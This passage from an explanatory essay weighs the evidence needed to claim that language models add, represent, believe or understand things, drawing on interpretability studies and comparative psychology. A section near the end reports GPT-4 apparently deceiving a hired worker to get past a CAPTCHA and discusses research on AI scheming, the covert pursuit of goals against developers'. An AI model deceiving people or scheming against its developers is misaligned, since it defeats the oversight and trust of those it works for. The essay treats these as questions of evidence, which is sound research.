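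Their main evidence against that assumption is *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others masked, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches found several circuits with little overlap. Three connections seemed to form a common core, but the model could still perform the task without any one of them. GPT-2 also has backup components for the sentence about John and Mary. If researchers suppress a component that copies "Mary" to the output, others in later layers compensate.

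Queloz and Beckmann are right that the inference is invalid. But a set of connections that works when everything else is masked may not be one the network uses when nothing is masked. The search could also find circuits that are less reliable on unusual problems. Some networks have no adequate substitute: Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on addition fell to 24% without the 28 neurons, so any backups it has recover little of the ability.

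If the circuit was idle on a problem, the researchers therefore have one less reason to trust the network's answer, but that isn't evidence that the answer came from a shortcut. They have to test the network separately on such problems, ideally using ones that a plausible shortcut would get wrong.

### When a heuristic contributes

The other inference is that a model lacks an ability because a crude rule, unreliable on its own, helped to produce its answer. Queloz and Beckmann call this the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*, and 36 + 59 is a good counterexample. An estimate of 92 is wrong, and infinitely many numbers end in 5, but the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct sum.

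The counterexample shows that heuristics can add up to a reliable procedure, but sometimes they don't, so each case has to be checked. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative. In the training reviews, certain actors' names tended to go with one verdict. The network learned to use the names, and swapping a name for one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed its answer. The name often settled the answer regardless of the rest of the review, rather than narrowing down the possibilities for other rules to choose between.

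A set of heuristics amounts to the general ability if the rules correct or complete one another throughout the range that the claim covers, including on problems the model has not seen. If the combination is right only where one of its rules happens to give the right answer, the model has only a set of heuristics. A set can also fall between these cases and work well over a limited range, and the claim should then cover only that range.

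Two-digit sums are a weak test of whether a large language model can add, because there are only 10,000 of them and most may have appeared in its training data. The citations are better evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, since it had to combine a volume number with a year that was not in the text. Neither case shows that it can add long numbers. The two paths work only while the estimate stays within about 5 of the true sum, whereas the carrying rule works for numbers of any length.

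That limit should lead to particular mistakes. If the estimate fails, the answer should have the right last digit but be off by a multiple of ten. If the last-digit path fails, the answer should be close but end in the wrong digit. Forgetting to carry can also make an answer ten too low, but 31 + 42 requires no carrying, so an answer of 63 or 83 would point to a bad estimate.

The diagnosis needs a similar test. The model reached its answer through preeclampsia, which shows that it did more than link the words of the prompt to a symptom. But this evidence comes from a single patient whose pregnancy and symptoms pointed to the same disease. A harder test would include pregnant patients whose symptoms pointed clearly to the gallbladder. If the preeclampsia features still determined the answer, the model would be relying on pregnancy much as the film classifier relied on actors' names.

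## Standards for attributing cognition to a model

If Claude passed the test with gallbladder patients, that would not settle whether it can diagnose illness in general or had only handled these patients well. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding this, some about how to run the experiments and others about what must happen inside the network.

### Six principles from research on babies and animals

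In 2025, Melanie Mitchell gave a talk at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, about what AI researchers could learn from psychologists who study babies and animals. Her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, lists six principles:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits. A monkey that looks as if it is smiling is actually terrified.
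2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Invent new variations of the test items.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a good score.
5. Consider whether a system has an ability that the test prevents it from showing.
6. Analyse the errors, and treat negative results as results.

The six recommendations cover method but don't specify how much evidence is enough. They do set a goal for the tests, which psychologists call *construct validity*. A test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is meant to measure. Scores on a benchmark of analogies, for example, should predict how well a model handles analogies elsewhere. Mitchell thinks most AI benchmarks fail this standard.

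Voudouris and colleagues give equal attention to the opposite mistake, missing an ability that is there. Their example is an early test of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the reward in the new place and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and psychologists concluded that they lacked the ability. Later work suggested that the dogs were distracted by the container and followed it instead of the reward. In other tasks, dogs do seem to keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want researchers to vary the conditions and find the source of a failure before concluding anything from it.

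### A rival explanation that the controls missed

It is hard to think of every rival explanation in advance. A 2007 study reported that infants prefer a helpful puppet. One of its controls tested whether infants just liked upward movement better than downward movement, and found no clear preference. But the study did not control for the climber's bounce.

In 2012, Scarf and colleagues showed infants three versions, as Mitchell recounts:

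| When the climber bounced | Puppet the infants preferred |
|---|---|
| Only after being helped | the helper |
| Only after being pushed down | the one that pushed it down |
| In both scenes | neither |

The last version is the most informative, because infants who cared about helping should still have chosen the helper when both scenes had a bounce. In 2015 J. K. Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied that the new scenes may have obscured the climber's goal. This reply in effect proposes an auxiliary factor.

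Researchers in 37 laboratories found no significant preference among infants in 2024, so there may be no effect for either helping or bouncing to explain. Establishing the effect firmly before arguing about its cause would have saved effort. AI researchers can usually repeat an experiment much more easily than psychologists who must recruit infants, but Mitchell complains that AI conferences tend to dismiss replications as "incremental".

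### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf name two errors that make people underrate language models. One of them, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a model fail even when it has the ability.

**Task demands.** One study found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

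**Limits on computing.** Researchers can choose how many times one experimental model reprocesses its activations before it answers. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks".

A small network that learned modular addition kept making mistakes for a while after its general circuit had formed, because the answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its output. It improved once training had removed those answers.

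The other error, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to treat any strategy that differs from the human one as incompetence, however well it works. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a model with a memorised table of sums cannot add, because the table is useless for new sums. But a model with a general method can add even if no person has ever used it.

Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that human cognition is the only proper standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from text that humans wrote. They reply that researchers have to start with human abilities but should use them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. They also insist that experiments must be able to settle whether a model has an ability. If the definition of adding included facts about neurons, a computer would fail by definition and there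 would be nothing to test. They therefore define an ability by its procedure, regardless of the material that carries it out.

They expect researchers to revise their concepts as they learn how models work, and perhaps to end up with new ones made for machines. But if researchers can keep adjusting the concept of planning to fit whatever models do, they will easily find that models plan. Researchers can avoid this by settling on the revised definition before running the next test.

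### When a network represents something

Researchers making claims about mechanisms often say that a network *represents* something, such as a board or a distance. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

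Carrying information is the easiest criterion to meet. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats a probe's ability to read the board from a network's activations as evidence that the activations carry information about the board. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, something carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Representations, however, can be false, so representing must involve more than carrying information in this sense.

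Othello-GPT illustrates all three criteria. Probes could decode the board from the network's activations, and editing the represented board changed the network's moves. The same edits also made the network misrepresent the game, because the moves so far had led to a different board.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of Harding's account. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so the same activations might represent a property for one task but not for another. The paper argues that this makes the concept of representation less general and therefore less useful for explanation. It also drops the criterion of misrepresentation. Harding includes this criterion because misrepresentation should explain failures, as representation explains successes, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. For example, Othello-GPT's misrepresentation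 of the board explains an illegal move only together with an account of how the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

Beliefs need more than this. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for something inside a language model that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. They set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

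| Requirement | What it means | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right about facts the model should know | "Paris is in France" comes out false |
| Coherence | Consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both come out true |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | It works for numbers but not for cities |
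| Use | It guides the model's output | Changing it has no effect on the answers |

Accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth, because it may instead detect another property that coincides with truth in any practical set of test sentences. Researchers can only use sentences whose truth is settled, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. In an earlier study, Herrmann and Levinstein found a cruder failure in probes that other researchers had trained on plain factual sentences. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had also trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

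We can check whether a model is coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not give both "even" and "odd" a high probability. But coherence alone is too weak a standard, because what most people in the West believe could be nearly as coherent as the truth.

### Two accounts of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann base their definition of understanding on what they call *sound circuitry*. This is any combination of internal features, connections and circuits that matches the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers when the model uses it. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if four conditions hold:

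| Condition | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound circuitry is present | The network never learned any | A network that has only memorised its training sums |
| The case activates it | It stays dormant | An arithmetic rule that responds only to a narrow range of numbers |
| It applies correctly to the case | The network feeds it the wrong input | TaxiGPT has a good map but loses track of its position |
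| It controls the output | Other mechanisms outweigh it | A model rejects a valid argument because its content is implausible |

In the last example, from research on syllogisms, a language model contains a circuit that uses only an argument's form to judge whether it is valid. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being edible fruits, because mechanisms that respond to the content interfered.

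Queloz and Beckmann separate the *depth* of a model's understanding from its *hold*. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably that circuitry determines what the model does. A model with deep understanding but a weak hold may get the same mixed score as one that reliably uses a shallow rule. The shallow model needs more basic training, while the one with a weak hold may only need further training to use what it has, or more room to reason. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment on balancing parentheses in which researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms in language models and accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

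Any claim that a model understands something must also state its *scope*, the range of cases and conditions it covers. It should name a task too, since a model may be able to explain a procedure it can't carry out.

Researchers could blame any wrong answer on a model's weak hold on an ability, much as von Osten blamed his horse's mistakes on stubbornness. To justify that explanation, they need to find the sound circuitry or, as with TaxiGPT's position, repair the supposed fault and see the errors decrease. Such evidence is scarce for the largest models, which nobody can fully reverse-engineer. For these models, Queloz and Beckmann accept partial evidence, such as performance on difficult new cases, but treat it as suggestive.

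Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a rival account. A system understands a property of something if it meets four criteria:

- It contains an adequate model of that thing.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- There are stable links between the parts of the model and the parts of the thing.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

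Freeborn explains memorising in terms of compression. Let *L*(*D*) be the length of a plain list of the data, *L*(*H*) the length of a hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

Suppose a list of 1,000 positions of Mars takes 20 digits per position, or 20,000 digits. If an ellipse takes 200 digits to describe and leaves a correction of 3 digits per position, the total is 3,200 digits. A table that repeats the list saves no digits. Shortcuts compress data too, as Freeborn points out, so the hypothesis must also capture patterns that hold in new data from the same source.

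On this account, understanding comes in degrees. Kepler understood orbits better than an astronomer with only a list of positions, and Newton understood them better than Kepler. A network that fits an ellipse and uses it for its predictions would therefore understand the shape of an orbit without understanding gravity.

Freeborn thinks that today's networks often meet the four criteria but have a "fractured" understanding, meaning that they rely on many fragments that each work locally rather than on a few principles they can reuse everywhere. Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has broken, and they argue that several overlapping mechanisms can make a network more robust. Suppose one network adds with a single rule and another with 500 local rules that together never fail. The single-rule network better fits Freeborn's ideal of unified principles.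 Queloz and Beckmann would have little reason to rank it higher, unless the 500 rules turned out to leave gaps.

### Should anyone use these words?

A more basic dispute is whether words such as "understanding" should be used to describe models at all. In 2019, Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina called for care with such "rich psychological terms". According to Gilestro's summary in *The Mimicry Trap*, they want researchers to apply these terms to animals and machines by the same standard. *Deflationists* go further and hold that cognitive terms do not apply to current models, or explain nothing about them.

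Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common arguments for this view in *Deflating Deflationism*. One is that a model with a real ability would not fail when someone slightly changes the question. They accept that such failures can count against an ability, but point out that people make similar mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. Language models have made a similar mistake with a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". They gave the traditional answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the riddle stated that the surgeon was a man.

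This reply is effective against inferences from an isolated failure. It is much less effective against failures that were predicted in advance on the assumption that the model uses a shortcut. For example, a model that treats the lower of two objects as the nearer one should make errors whenever the lower object is farther away. If it does, the deflationist can explain specifically what the model is doing instead. But this is only a reason to deny one ability of one model, and deflationists need a reason to deny such abilities in general.

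The other argument relies on how models work or how they came about. One version is that a model only predicts the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this is often compatible with the model having reasoned. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem, so a network might learn logic in order to predict. They make an exception for reports of conscious experience, because a model trained on many human reports could produce its own without having any experiences. In that case, training is a competing explanation for the model's reports.

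Some versions of the argument say that a model with the wrong history cannot understand. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text cannot express communicative intent because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what speakers intend because this helps it predict their words. That would answer the claim that models contain no such representation, but it doesn't address the view that meaning requires a real exchange with a listener.

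Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the term "Justaism" for the habit of dismissing models as "just" something simple. They complain that people who dismiss models this way rarely specify which capacity is missing. Gilestro makes a similar complaint and asks sceptics what a model would have to do to change their minds. The answer must describe a test that someone could run, apply equally to people and animals, and stay fixed once the results arrive. It would be fair to ask enthusiasts, in turn, which result would make them withdraw a claim.

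Grzankowski and colleagues call their position modest inflationism. They think the fact that people already describe chatbots as believing and wanting things deserves some weight, unless there is evidence against those descriptions. They apply this only to mental states that philosophers can define in undemanding terms. For example, a belief might be an internal state that has content and plays the usual role of beliefs in producing behaviour. They admit that such a thin definition may not capture everything about human belief, but argue that a model that met it would still have a genuine mental state. They are much more cautious about consciousness.

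Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who rely on models can't avoid the concept of understanding even if they avoid the word. They imagine a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's unusual diagnosis:

1. The doctor looks up the model's benchmark score, which is 95%. The model could have got that score with shortcuts that fail on this patient.
2. She looks for its record on similar patients. But which patients are similar depends on what disease this patient has, which is what she wants to find out.
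3. She therefore has to ask how the model reached its answer, for example whether the answer would change if the causes of the disease did, and whether it fits what the model says about treatment.

Philosophers use these same questions to define understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a deflationist who distinguishes trustworthy from untrustworthy pattern-matching has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

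The argument succeeds against people who say it doesn't matter how a model reaches its answers, but it is less decisive against deflationists. The doctor needs to know whether the process is reliable for patients like this one, and she could describe that in terms of causes and circuits without calling it understanding. Queloz and Beckmann would say that she then has the concept without the word. But Bender and colleagues think understanding language also involves communicative intent, which the doctor's questions leave out, so her concept is narrower than the one they deny to models.

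### Tests for dangerous abilities

Safety researchers test whether models can deceive people, make plans or copy themselves to other computers. In one early test, GPT-4 appeared to deceive a worker it had hired online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Mitchell objected that people had prompted and guided the model throughout, so the test is weak evidence that the model deceived anyone on its own initiative.

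In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developers' goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They thought the ape researchers had been too ready to see human traits in the animals, had relied too much on anecdotes and had lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. They warned researchers who study scheming against the same mistakes.

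*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a strict rule for avoiding overattribution. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of an ability only if there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. The reason might be that the model has a certain feature, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to.

Rushing shows that the rule leads to an absurd result when combined with three plausible assumptions. First, if the feature is present, passing the test makes the ability more likely. Second, if the feature is absent, failing the test makes the ability less likely. Third, if a model has passed, learning that it has the feature makes the ability even more likely. The invented numbers below satisfy all of this, starting from a 30% probability that the model has the ability.

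| | The model passes | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the ability if the feature is present | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of the ability if the feature is absent | 10% | 0% |
| Overall chance of the ability, which the rule keeps the same | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of the feature that this requires | 25% | 50% |

After a pass, the total is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. After a failure, the chances in the top two rows are lower, so the feature must become more likely to keep the total at 30%. Failing the test would therefore be evidence that the model has the feature that makes the ability likely. By the same reasoning, as Rushing puts it, a trash can that fails to answer our questions would be more likely to have words connected to the world.

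Rushing considers a weaker rule, under which behaviour counts as very slight evidence, and argues that it either has the same problem or implies that sophisticated behaviour is very common. He recommends dropping the rule and letting models' behaviour change our theories of what produces it.

His argument doesn't make a badly controlled test good evidence. A critic can say that the CAPTCHA episode is nearly worthless as evidence of independent deception because a heavily guided model would have behaved the same way without that ability. This objection is to one test and doesn't commit the critic to a rule about behaviour in general. Summerfield and colleagues can also ask for controls and a clearer theory without relying on the strict rule.

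### Matching the claim to the evidence

The scheme below combines these proposals, and none of the researchers has endorsed it. It uses depth in pictures as its example, and the claims generally get stronger from top to bottom.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model answers these depth questions correctly | A score on new questions, with the test conditions stated |
| Its success does not come from a particular shortcut | Success on questions where that shortcut gives the wrong answer |
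| Its activations carry information about depth | A probe that does clearly better than on an untrained network, and better than simple cues such as position |
| It represents depth | Edits to that information that change its answers as predicted, and controls that rule out a general bias |
| It can judge depth in a stated range of scenes | Reliable success across that range when all the plausible shortcuts mislead, ideally with evidence that represented depth determines the answers |
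| It understands the layout of those scenes | Evidence of a general internal procedure that reliably controls its answers, including in related tasks |

A model need not meet the rows in order. Qwen3-VL-8B carries depth information but often gives the answer that height in the picture suggests.

A claim that a model lacks an ability needs more evidence than a low score, which shows only that the model failed a test. Before making the claim, researchers should remove other likely causes of the failure and confirm that the model still fails. If they can examine the network, they should also check whether it contains a sound procedure that something else is overriding.

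The proposals conflict over several rows. Comparative psychologists seldom have anything like a probe, and the methods recommended by Mitchell and by Voudouris and colleagues could establish an ability from well-controlled behaviour alone. Queloz and Beckmann would consider this evidence incomplete because it can't separate depth from hold. In the fourth row, Harding's criteria would establish only that the model represents depth for the task tested, while *Representation in large language models* favours a claim that applies across tasks.

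The standards conflict more sharply over whether a model must use the same mechanism everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement means that one way of reading a model's beliefs should work for every subject. Queloz and Beckmann let a model use different circuits in different cases, provided that each is sound. Although the first standard concerns belief and the second understanding, a model that stores truths about numbers and cities in separate ways would fall short only of Herrmann and Levinstein's.

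Grzankowski and colleagues would also disagree with requiring evidence before each claim, as the scheme does, and might see this as unfair to models. They would let people speak of a model's beliefs, in the thin sense, until someone produces evidence against doing so. Deflationists could accept the first five rows and refuse the last, or rewrite it without the word "understands".

Gilestro would want every claim to specify the system it describes. The answer may differ for a language model alone, the same model after training as a chatbot, and a product that gives it memory and tools. If a model can judge depth only with a program that measures the picture, the claim in the fifth row might be true of the model and program together but not of the model alone.
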